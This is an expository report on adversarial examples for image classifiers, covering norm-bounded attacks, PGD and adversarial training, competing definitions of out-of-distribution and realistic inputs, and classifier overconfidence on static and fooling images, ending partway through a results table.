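# Out-of-distribution adversarial examples, norm-bounded attacks and the definition of realism

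## Classifiers, data distributions and norm-bounded attacks

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known cases are photographs. In one, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a picture of a panda, and an image classifier labels the result a gibbon, although a person still sees a panda. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces the interest in such small changes to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who reported them in image classifiers in 2013.

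Most research since then has limited attackers to small changes and used a norm, a mathematical measure of length, to define "small". Attackers outside the laboratory can also submit heavily edited photographs, images drawn from scratch, or plain noise. Many such inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning they do not resemble samples from the source of the model's training data. Researchers would like to know how these inputs relate to the small changes they usually study, and which attacked inputs should count as realistic.

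### Classifiers and the training distribution

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. Most image classifiers finally rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and people read the results as confidences, such as 0.95 for "cat" and 0.03 for "dog". The rescaling does not guarantee that 95 of every 100 images with a score of 0.95 for "cat" are cats.

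A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three brightness values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 3,072 numbers in total. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, these numbers are the coordinates of one point in a 3,072-dimensional cube. With 256 brightness levels per value, the cube contains about 10^7,398 different images. Nearly all of them look like television static, but the classifier still gives each one a score for every class.

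Photographs of cats and trucks occupy a tiny part of the cube. The training distribution, P, is the probability distribution from which the labeled training images and ordinary test images are drawn. Nobody has a formula for P, so researchers estimate a classifier's accuracy by counting its correct answers on samples they held back from training. A high count is good evidence that the classifier will do well on further draws from P, but very little evidence about how it will do on points that P almost never produces.

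The true label of an input is the class it belongs to by the ground truth of the task, regardless of what the classifier returns. A test image from P comes with its true label. For any other point in the cube, a person or a rule has to supply the label, but an image of static has no true label.

A threat model defines what counts as a successful attack by specifying what the attacker knows and which inputs the attacker may submit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any error or a particular one, such as getting a malicious program classified as harmless. They advise assuming that the attacker has the complete model and its parameters, since defenders cannot count on keeping a method secret. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy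 to refute.

### The norm-bounded attack

The attacker starts from a seed x, an unmodified image with true label y, and adds a perturbation δ, a list of 3,072 small changes. Two norms are in common use for the size of δ:

- L∞ is the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

A norm-bounded attack may move the seed by at most ε in the chosen norm. Write J for the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, which is large when the classifier gives the true label little confidence. The attacker then has to solve a constrained maximisation:

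maximise J(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attack succeeds if the predicted label of x + δ is no longer y. In this problem, the seed is drawn at random from P, so the attacker cannot choose it. Gilmer and colleagues treat this restriction as a separate assumption about the attacker.

The usual bound for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in L∞, according to Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Every brightness value may go up or down by 8 of its 255 steps. The largest L2 change under this rule comes from moving all 3,072 values by the full amount:

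√(3,072 × (8/255)²) ≈ 55.43 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74.

An actual attack can fall slightly short of this figure because attackers clip the result to valid pixel values, so a value already at 0 cannot go lower (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). Salvatore and colleagues give 512 as the expected squared distance between two random points in the cube, which corresponds to a distance of about 22.6, or about thirteen times the figure for the attack.

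The two norms allow different perturbations even when their bounds are matched in size. An L2 bound of 1.74 allows an attacker to turn one pixel from pure black to pure white, because changing its three color values by 1 each gives an L2 norm of √3 ≈ 1.73. An L∞ bound of 8/255 forbids that change but allows a faint change to every pixel.

Small changes to every input can add up to a large change in a model's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed why using a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its n inputs. If the attacker shifts each input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The perturbation's L∞ norm is ε regardless of n, but its effect on the score grows with n. For n = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the score rises by about 96m. Goodfellow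 and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for this to apply to them too. Their fast gradient sign method follows from this argument. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then shifts each input by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, in a single step.

### Projected gradient descent, adversarial training and robust accuracy

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many smaller ones. The attacker begins at the seed or at a random point within ε of it, and repeats

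xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign ∇J(xₜ, y)),

where α is the step size, ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and Π is the projection, which moves any point that has strayed outside the allowed region back to the nearest point inside. (The attacker climbs the loss; the word "descent" comes from treating this as descent on the negative loss.) For L∞ the projection only has to clip each value to within ε of the seed's. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that other attacks that follow gradients would probably not do much better.

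Adversarial training uses the attack as part of the training. Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ with a low average loss on P. Mądry and colleagues looked for parameters with a low average *worst-case* loss:

minimise over θ the average, for (x, y) from P, of the maximum of J(x + δ, y) over all allowed δ.

In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each training image, replaces the image with the result, keeps the original label and updates the model. Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, with the bound of 8 brightness steps. It classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

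Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every perturbation the attack allows. Researchers can't test every perturbation, so they run strong attacks and count the images the classifier still gets right. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. The 2017 network's accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be less robust than first reported. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, describe certification procedures, which prove that no perturbation within ε changes the prediction for a given image. The share of images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound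 on robust accuracy. Exact certification is NP-complete, and in practice it is too slow for large networks.

The problem persists, although Mądry's percentages are now out of date. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues measured 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy for a standard CIFAR-10 network. They judge that even networks built for robustness remain far behind human vision after a decade of work.

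### The two jobs of the norm bound

The limit ε has to be small enough that the true label stays the same and the input still looks natural. If x is a cat and the attacker can change it only a little, then x + δ is still a cat, so "dog" can be marked wrong without anyone relabelling the input. Carlini and colleagues explicitly state label preservation as an assumption. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as learning from a labeller that copies labels from nearby points. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy on P is a lower bound on accuracy against any norm-bounded attacker, and their proof requires that the true label never change within ε of a point that P can produce.

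The second purpose of the norm bound is to stand in for visual similarity. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) describes an adversarial example as visually indistinguishable from a natural one, notes that human perception is hard to define rigorously, and settles for the L∞ bound as the most popular substitute. Mądry and colleagues likewise chose the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity.

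A small enough ε both preserves an image's true label and keeps the image looking natural, but a larger change can do one without the other. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog gives a natural image with a different label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mention this swap in *Position* as the uninteresting attack that the norm is meant to exclude. Drawing a thick line across a handwritten 3 preserves the label, but the image no longer looks like an ordinary sample of handwriting. If every value may move by more than 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, as Mądry and colleagues observed about an earlier evaluation at ε = 0.7. Accuracy on such images is meaningless because uniform grey has no true label.

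Goodfellow and colleagues used the precision of the image format to justify a small ε. An image with 8 bits per value discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to anything smaller. This argument does not cover the now standard ε of 8/255, which is eight times that limit. The larger figure rests on the observation that people still recognise the image. Goodfellow and colleagues had already relied on the same kind of observation for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where they allowed ε = 0.25 on the grounds that each pixel is in effect either ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. These exact values therefore depend on a judgement about human perception. Researchers can check against data whether a given ball of radius ε contains only one class.

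The norm is a crude measure of how different two images look. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of images that lie at the same L2 distance from one original but look dramatically different from one another. They also note that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but a large one in any of these norms. A norm bound therefore excludes many changes that would preserve an image's label and appearance. Researchers who drop the bound need another way to determine an attacked input's true label and whether the input looks natural, and they have usually relied on human judges for both.

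### Why researchers adopted the bound, and the objection to it

The bound is useful because it is precise. Given a model, a seed and an ε, there is a definite answer to whether an adversarial example exists. Laboratories can compare defences on equal terms, and attackers can use gradients to help find adversarial examples. Mangal and colleagues see no comparable alternative, because nobody can define semantic similarity in a way that permits proof. A second neural network could measure similarity, but an attacker could then try to fool both it and the classifier.

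Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that this precise game matches almost no real attack. Their paper carries some weight as self-criticism, since Goodfellow is one of its authors. They found the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences, many of which appealed to security, and they set against those rules a classification of attackers by what each may submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
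|---|---|
| A change that nobody can distinguish from the seed | None found |
| Any change that preserves the content of a given seed | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks or sounds unsuspicious | A disguise that passes both a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Anything that carries a required content or payload | Spam, or malware that still runs |
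| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Subtlety may help the attacker in some of the following cases, but none of them requires it. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer composes a message from scratch and has no original to stay close to. The literature's favourite example is a stop sign with a subtle pattern that misleads a self-driving car, but a vandal can knock the sign over instead. Gilmer and colleagues add that an attacker can also succeed with no perturbation, by submitting ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, and that several defences against small perturbations make this easier because they raise the ordinary error rate. In a dissenting passage of the same paper, Goodfellow replied that ordinary test sets also represent deployment poorly, and that for security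 it matters more whether errors are easy to find and repeat than how many there are.

Defenders of the norm bound concede most of this. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited" but defend it as an exercise. They argue that robustness to small perturbations does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, while a model that fails on small perturbations will almost certainly fail on realistic attacks too. Mangal and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations a minimal requirement, and Rando and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. According to the 2018 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues intended the problem as a toy from the start and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems.

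That hope has less support than the argument from necessity. Gilmer and colleagues took the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken under the L∞ rules, and reduced its accuracy to 0% by changing only background pixels, by any amount. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused errors, and the median number of attempts before an error was six. This is one small network from 2017, and Mangal and colleagues cite later work in which training against norm-bounded attacks did help against some other kinds. Still, neither result justifies inferring general safety from a good score within the ε-ball.

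The argument from necessity assumes that the real attacker can set every pixel value at will. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that the threat model is too strong in this respect, as well as too weak in others. Someone who can only stick tape on a road sign cannot produce most of the perturbations in an L∞ ball, so a model might fail the toy test and still withstand that person. The argument does hold for an attacker who uploads files directly, but Rando and colleagues (2025) describe even the toy problem of norm-bounded attacks as largely unsolved.

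## What makes an adversarial example out-of-distribution

A norm-bounded attack starts from a known input and limits how far that input may be changed, but its definition does not specify whether the result still resembles the training data. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) point out this gap in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*. They describe ordinary adversarial examples as out-of-distribution because the added noise moves the image away from P. Other researchers use the same term when the attacker starts from something unlike the training data, such as a picture of static. These usages cover different inputs, so each needs its own definition.

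### Where the attack starts and where it ends

As before, f(x) is the label that the classifier predicts for x, and ε is the limit on the perturbation δ. Let Q be any distribution over images other than P. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Q might yield handwritten digits, photographs of mushrooms or random pixel values. An adversarial example x is OOD in the seed sense if its seed z came from Q:

x = z + δ, where z ~ Q, Q ≠ P, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x) = t.

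Here ~ means "is a random draw from", and t is the label the attacker wants. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Better the Devil you Know*, with essentially this definition. Their formal version omits the norm bound, but most of their attacks impose one.

The condition Q ≠ P is weak on its own. If Q yields an ordinary draw from P 99 times out of 100 and static otherwise, Q differs from P, but nearly every seed is the kind of image the classifier trained on. Sehwag and colleagues avoid this by also requiring that Q and P share no classes. CIFAR-10 has no class for mushrooms or the digit 3, so pictures of either can serve as OOD seeds.

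In the result sense, only the end point matters. Write S(P) for the set of plausible samples of P. An adversarial example x is OOD in the result sense if

x ∉ S(P), whatever its seed.

An attacker who adds heavy static to a photograph of a cat produces an input that is OOD only in the result sense, since the seed came from P. If the attacker instead starts from static and can change every pixel by any amount, the result could be a realistic photograph of an airplane, which is OOD only in the seed sense. A small ε rules out this second case, because changing the pixels of static by 8 brightness steps still leaves static.

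Work on OOD detectors often gives a perturbed input the same status as its seed. An OOD detector g returns 1 for an input it accepts as coming from P and 0 for one it rejects. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena et al., 2024) calls a detector robust if g(x + δ) gives the correct verdict on x for every δ within the bound. This convention is sensible while δ is too small to change the input's status. Under the result sense, it can give the wrong answer, since even a small perturbation may move a point just inside S(P) outside it.

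### Plausible samples and the support of P

"Plausible" is vague. A sharper criterion seems to be that an input is OOD if P could not have produced it, meaning that it lies outside the support of P. A point is in the support if P assigns positive probability to every neighbourhood of it, however small. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes OOD inputs this way, and also more loosely as inputs that differ significantly from the training data.

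The criterion works when P is stated explicitly and its support has sharp boundaries. In one experiment, Madan and colleagues drew every coordinate of a data point uniformly between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other. Anyone can therefore check that a point with a coordinate of 15 is outside the support.

Photographs are different because cameras add noise. Suppose a camera records x = s + n, where s is the image a noiseless camera would record and n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every value. If p₀ is the distribution of the noiseless images, the density of the recorded ones is

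p(x) = ∫ p₀(s) · N(x; s, σ²I) ds,

where N(x; s, σ²I) is the bell-shaped Gaussian density centred on s. That density is tiny far from s but never zero, so p(x) is positive for every x. The support of P is then the whole space, and no input at all lies outside it, static included.

An image can be in the support and still be extremely improbable. At distance d from s, the Gaussian density is lower than its peak by a factor of exp(−d²/2σ²). If σ is 2 of the 255 brightness steps and d² is 512, the figure Salvatore and colleagues give for two random points in the CIFAR-10 cube, this factor is about 10^−1,800,000. A camera pointed at a cat will in practice never record static, yet the support criterion puts the static and the cat in the same set.

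Even when brightness is rounded to 256 levels, Gaussian noise gives some probability to each of the 10^7,398 possible images, so none falls outside the support. Real sensor noise is not exactly Gaussian and may have a maximum. The edge of the support would then depend on the most extreme noise a sensor can ever produce, which cannot be determined from any collection of photographs. If P leaves out the noise, and noiseless images fill only a thin slice of the cube, practically every real photograph falls outside the support, because real photographs all contain noise. Almost every new test photograph would also count as OOD if P were just the list of training images.

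Random noise is also relevant to adversarial attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) argues that errors on images with small adversarial perturbations and errors on images with random Gaussian noise are manifestations of the same phenomenon.

S(P) therefore has to be a matter of degree, with a threshold. The obvious choice is a threshold on density, but the image with the highest density may look nothing like a typical sample.

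### True labels and correct outputs

An input's position relative to P does not settle what the classifier should return for it. That depends on whether the input has a true label. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, write o(x) for the true label and let o be undefined for images that belong to no class. They call x an unrestricted adversarial example if

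o(x) exists and f(x) ≠ o(x).

This condition does not involve P, a seed or a norm. A misclassified image can satisfy it whether it comes from inside P, like a test photograph, or from outside, like a charcoal sketch of a cat. "Unrestricted" means only that no restriction applies, not that the image is far from the data. Song and colleagues define a norm-bounded example as a misclassified image that has a true label and lies within ε of a correctly classified test image with the same label, so every norm-bounded example is also an unrestricted one.

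If o(x) exists, it is the correct output, even for OOD inputs, although a cautious system may be allowed to abstain. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which a model could abstain on any attacked image, and only a confident wrong label counted as a mistake.

If o(x) does not exist, every class on the list is wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues used an older name for such inputs, the "rubbish class", and wanted the classifier to spread its confidence almost evenly over the classes, which for CIFAR-10 means about 0.1 each. Sehwag and colleagues instead give the classifier an extra output for rejected inputs, called the background class, and train it to put OOD images there. This is safe only because their definition of OOD excludes all images of known classes, even those that are unlike the training data.

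The missing label also changes what an attacker can try to achieve. An untargeted attack is one that aims for any error. When the seed z has the true label o(z), the attack succeeds if

f(z + δ) ≠ o(z).

A picture of static has no o(z), so the inequality has no right-hand side and cannot define a successful attack. Sehwag and colleagues give this as one reason for running only targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks a label t in advance and succeeds if f(z + δ) = t. They either chose t at random from the labels other than the current prediction or used the label with the lowest score. For the same reason, they report no accuracy on OOD images.

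If any change of prediction counts as a success, an untargeted attack on an image of static can succeed by replacing one wrong answer, such as "truck", with another, such as "horse". A better criterion treats any confident label as an error, as Goodfellow and colleagues did when they counted any class probability above 0.5 on a rubbish input. But an unmodified image of static may already exceed that threshold, so the attacker would succeed without changing anything.

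Sehwag and colleagues give two reasons to keep a norm bound even when the seed has no label for the bound to preserve. First, the attacker may need to keep the seed's content. For example, someone who wants a moderation system to block a harmless picture must not make the picture objectionable. Second, a bound lets researchers measure how close the nearest successful attack is to an arbitrary starting point. Sehwag and colleagues acknowledge that, for seeds of pure noise, an attacker could drop the bound and succeed more often.

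### New classes and known classes in new conditions

A definition of OOD that lumps together inputs with and without a true label is of limited use to a designer, because the two call for opposite responses. Karunanayake and colleagues separate them by the kind of shift involved. A semantic shift introduces classes that the classifier never trained on. A covariate shift keeps the classes but changes how the inputs look, for example through a new style, a new domain or an adversarial perturbation. They use "adversarial OOD" for inputs that combine both shifts, such as a perturbed picture of an unknown class.

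*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced two collections of real, unmodified photographs for testing classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 pictures of ImageNet classes that a standard network of the time misclassified. ImageNet-O contains 2,000 pictures of classes outside the 1,000 that the network nevertheless labelled with high confidence. For example, ImageNet has a class for triceratops but none for Tyrannosaurus rex, so a classifier should have low confidence on a picture of a Tyrannosaurus rex. A detector should therefore reject the images in ImageNet-O but let the classifier label those in ImageNet-A.

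The evidence that ImageNet-A is OOD comes from the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images through the features that a neural network extracts from them. Hendrycks and colleagues found a distance of about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and about 50 between ImageNet-A and the validation set. ImageNet-A as a whole therefore meets the low bar of Q ≠ P, but the distance does not show that any single picture is implausible under P. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs of dragonflies, kept the 8,925 that passed a filter for difficulty, then chose 80 by hand. A filter this severe would change the statistics of a set even if every photograph in it were a plausible draw from P.

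Some researchers avoid the question by defining "in-distribution" through labels alone. *CODEs* (2021) counts an image as in-distribution if it could receive one of the classifier's K labels, and as OOD otherwise. In the notation above, x is OOD exactly when o(x) does not exist. Whether an input is OOD then determines the correct output, since the classifier should label in-distribution inputs and reject the rest. But this definition ignores the training distribution. If every training photograph shows a cat in daylight, a cat in thick fog still counts as in-distribution, although the classifier's accuracy on held-out samples is poor evidence of how it will do in fog. This report defines OOD relative to P and treats the existence of a true label as a separate question.

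### The training distribution and the world

Being OOD is also different from being unrealistic. Call W the world distribution, meaning the distribution of inputs that the deployed system's environment could produce. W is this reference's own device and not a standard term. For the camera of a self-driving car, P covers whatever the people who assembled the training set happened to collect, while W covers everything the car may meet on the road, including accidents and bad weather. An input is realistic and still OOD if

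x ∈ S(W) and x ∉ S(P).

Several papers rely on this distinction without naming it. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) studied vehicles in strange positions and wrote that some of the poses "are OoD yet exist in the real world". Their examples include Internet photographs of overturned vehicles. They also mention a fatal crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, a view they say might have been OOD.

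W depends on the deployment. For example, a chest X-ray is a realistic input for a hospital's software but not for a road camera. W is also best defined without the attacker's own actions, because otherwise anything the attacker submitted would be realistic by definition, and the word would no longer distinguish one attack from another.

Inputs can also be plausible under P without being realistic. To control P completely, Madan and colleagues trained classifiers on about half a million computer-generated images, each showing an object of uniform material against a constant background. These images are typical samples of that P, but a camera in an ordinary street would be very unlikely to produce one.

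### Distance from the data and plausibility under P

The norm bound limits distance from particular images, while S(P) depends on what P might produce. To compare the two properties, "within ε of a sample of P" has to mean within ε of an image somebody has collected. Song and colleagues measure distance this way, using a finite set of test images. If any possible draw from P counted as a sample, every plausible image would itself be a sample, at distance zero, and the comparison would be trivial.

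| | Plausible under P | Implausible under P |
|---|---|---|
| Within ε of a collected sample | A collected photograph with fresh sensor noise of a step or two | A collected photograph with a faint checkerboard over it, alternate pixels 8 steps lighter and 8 darker |
| Farther than ε from every collected sample | A new photograph of a different cat | Static |

Each of these inputs becomes adversarial if somebody submits it to cause an error and the classifier's output is wrong. An input can be close to a real image and still be implausible. The checkerboard stays within the usual L∞ bound of 8/255, but ordinary cameras do not leave such a pattern across a clear sky. The uniform data of Madan and colleagues give an example that doesn't depend on judgements about cameras. If a collected point has a coordinate of 9.99, adding 0.05 moves it past the edge at 10 and out of the distribution.

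The new cat shows that a plausible image need not be close to a collected one. To lie within 8/255 of a collected photograph, a new one would have to match it to within 8 steps in all 3,072 values, and photographs of two different cats practically never do. Plausible images that are far from collected ones can also be errors that somebody searched for. Madan and colleagues started from a correctly classified rendered image and moved the virtual camera slightly, staying within the range of positions used in training. For ResNet18, a common network, they found a misclassified image in 71% of attempts, with an average change in camera position of 1.83% of the available range. Moving the camera shifts the outline of the object, which will usually change some pixels by much more than 8 steps. The figures date from 2021, and the tested networks were already far from perfect on these images, but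 the researchers had set P themselves and could be sure that the misclassified images came from inside it.

Nobody can be certain that a photograph is in-distribution. When Madan and colleagues repeated the search on ImageNet, they used a second network to generate the new views and called the results only approximately in-distribution.

### Five cases

The simplest of the five is static that a CIFAR-10 classifier labels as an airplane. Goodfellow and colleagues produced it by drawing random pixel values and moving them one step in the direction that raised the "airplane" score. Sehwag and colleagues later used PGD to get the same label from Gaussian noise. The input is OOD in both senses. It is within ε of its seed, but the seed is not a sample of P, so the bound does not keep the input near the data. Static has no true label, so it is not an unrestricted adversarial example, and the correct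 output is a rejection or low confidence. Under W it is implausible for a working camera, though a broken sensor might produce something like it. Sehwag and colleagues add that an attacker could realistically use such an input wherever nobody checks whether submissions are meaningful.

A photograph perturbed with PGD is harder to categorize. Its seed came from P, so it is not OOD in the seed sense. The correct output is still the original photograph's label, provided that ε is small enough to preserve it. Researchers disagree about whether such inputs are OOD in the result sense. Madan and colleagues depict them outside the training distribution. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) argues that they "should be regarded as in-distribution" and supports this with an experiment in which OOD detectors flagged few of them.

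That experiment is weak evidence because it used a bound of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one, and because a detector's failure to flag an image does not show that the image is a plausible sample of P. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many detectors instead test whether the input produces unusual features inside the network or an unconfident prediction. PGD attacks on a classifier tend to produce confident predictions, so a detector that relies on confidence may accept the image for that reason alone.

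An image of a school bus lying on its side has a true label, "school bus". It is OOD in the result sense because nearly all training photographs show buses upright, and it is realistic because buses do overturn. An actual photograph of such a bus has no seed. Alcorn and colleagues also generated poses by rotating 3D models, where the original pose serves as the seed, although no norm limits the change in pixels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places their method on the boundary between adversarial robustness and OOD generalisation (accuracy on inputs from new distributions).

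For the median object, Inception-v3, a standard network in 2018, classified only 3.09% of random poses correctly. Many of those poses are stranger than any seen on a road, so the figure is not an estimate of the error rate under W. But a rotation of about 8 to 10 degrees could be enough to cause an error, and a bus at that angle may well be a plausible sample of P.

The bus also shows why rejecting every OOD input is a poor policy. Alcorn and colleagues note that a car facing an unknown object cannot just refuse to classify it, because the car has to estimate at least some of the object's properties to limit the damage. The label-based rule in *CODEs* handles this case well because it counts the bus as in-distribution and so requires the correct label, but it obscures why the classifier fails.

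Suppose next that an attacker uses a generative model, a network trained to produce new images, to make a handwritten 7 that a classifier labels as a 3. Song and colleagues attacked classifiers this way. The generated digit is not an altered copy of a collected image, and it usually lies farther than ε from all of them. Whether it has a true label and whether it is OOD both depend on how it looks, not on how the attacker made it. If it is a clear 7, its true label is "7" and it is an unrestricted adversarial example. A good generator imitates P, so this 7 may be as plausible a sample as any test digit. A worse generator may leave broken strokes or smudges that no writer in the dataset made, in which case the 7 is OOD but keeps its label. If the result is a squiggle, it has no true label and the classifier should reject it.

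The last of the five is an image halfway between two classes. It has no single true label, so neither class is a clear mistake, and the image cannot be an unrestricted adversarial example. Ambiguous images were invalid as attacks in Brown and colleagues' contest. The classifier should have low confidence in any single class, perhaps dividing its score between the two candidates. High confidence in an unrelated third class would be wrong, but the image would still not be an unrestricted adversarial example or a successful attack under the contest's rules.

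An ambiguous image can lie inside or outside S(P). An even blend of a cat photograph and a truck photograph looks like a double exposure and is implausible under P, but a hurried digit that could be a 4 or a 9 may well be a plausible sample from a handwriting dataset. Whether an image is in-distribution therefore doesn't determine whether it has a true label. Ambiguity also means that a change in a classifier's answer isn't always evidence of a fault. If an attacker gradually fades a picture of a cat into a picture of a truck, even a perfect classifier has to change its answer somewhere along the way, and it may do so where the image is ambiguous.

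## Confident predictions on inputs that belong to no class

Standard networks often assign a class with high confidence to images that have no true label. An attacker can find static or abstract patterns that a network will assign to almost any chosen class with near certainty. Training the network to withstand small changes to photographs does not reliably fix this. Some researchers now think that this weakness and the vulnerability to small changes have the same geometric cause.

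### Evolved images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for such images with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm stored the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step it altered a stored image at random, ran the network on the result, and replaced the stored image for any class in which the new image scored higher. One version started from random static and altered individual pixel values. The other altered a small formula that computed each pixel's colour from its position. Such formulas tend to produce stripes and repeated shapes.

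Within 50 generations, the search produced static for each of the ten digits that an MNIST network classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. Static worked less well against AlexNet, an ImageNet network. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although confidence reached at least 99% for 45 of them. With the formula-based patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

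The patterns suggest why this happens. The image that AlexNet labelled "starfish" contained the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. A classifier only has to tell its classes apart, and a patch of orange on blue may be enough to separate starfish from the other 999. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the network estimates p(y | x), the probability of a label given an image, but not p(x), the probability of the image itself. The region it assigns to a class can therefore extend far beyond the examples of that class.

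Some of these patterns may have a true label. People could recognise some of them once they knew the intended class, and the researchers judged by eye which images were unrecognisable. The static more clearly lacks a true label.

One remedy is to put the fooling images in a class of their own and retrain. This failed on MNIST, where Nguyen and colleagues repeated the cycle 15 times, until fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and the search still found new ones that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, one round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same kind of formula in the fooling class. It had learned to detect the drawing method, which would not help against an attacker who uses a different one.

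### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a very common type of network, some of this overconfidence is unavoidable. A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with the function max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a fixed choice of which units are at zero, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum plus a constant. The network thus divides the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within any one region the score for class k is

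fₖ(x) = vₖ · x + aₖ,

where the weights vₖ and the constant aₖ belong to that region.

Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. The points αx move outward along a straight ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't re-enter it, and because there are finitely many, the ray must eventually stay in a single region for good. Let k be the class with the largest value of vₖ · x there. Softmax, the usual rescaling of scores into confidences, gives class k a confidence of

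1 / (1 + Σ exp(α(vⱼ − vₖ) · x + aⱼ − aₖ)),

where the sum runs over all other classes j. Every (vⱼ − vₖ) · x is negative, so each exponential shrinks to zero as α grows, and the confidence approaches 1. The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights in the region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition, and it covers almost every direction x.

Confidence rises quickly with α. With two classes, equal constants and a score gap of 0.1 at α = 1, the confidence is about 52%. At α = 100 the gap is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%. The argument doesn't depend on the training data, so collecting more can't remove the effect. Dividing all scores by a constant T, called the temperature, is a common correction for overconfidence, but here it only means that α has to be larger to reach the same confidence. Some other architectures, such as radial basis function networks,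 avoid the problem. In these networks, each score is a sum of bumps centred on training points. Far from all of those points, every bump is close to zero, so each of K classes gets a confidence of about 1/K.

The theorem requires α to grow without limit, but pixel values stop at 1, so no CIFAR-10 image is farther than √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the all-black one. The ray may leave the cube of valid images long before it enters its final region, so a ReLU network could satisfy the theorem and still have low confidence on every image of static.

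Hein and colleagues scaled up images of uniform noise until a standard CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1, which pushes about 88% of the values above 1. They then clipped the values to the valid range. A clipped image is no longer on the ray, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it, and the evidence for overconfidence on bounded images is experimental. After clipping, 99.9% of the images still had a confidence above 95%.

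The same paper proposed a form of adversarial training on noise. For each noise image, PGD finds the point within an L∞ distance of 0.3 where the network is most confident in any class, and training then lowers that confidence. Mean confidence on CIFAR-10 networks changed as follows (0.1 is the minimum with ten classes):

| Input | Standard training | Training on plain noise | Training on attacked noise |
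|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise after a PGD attack | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Photographs of other classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

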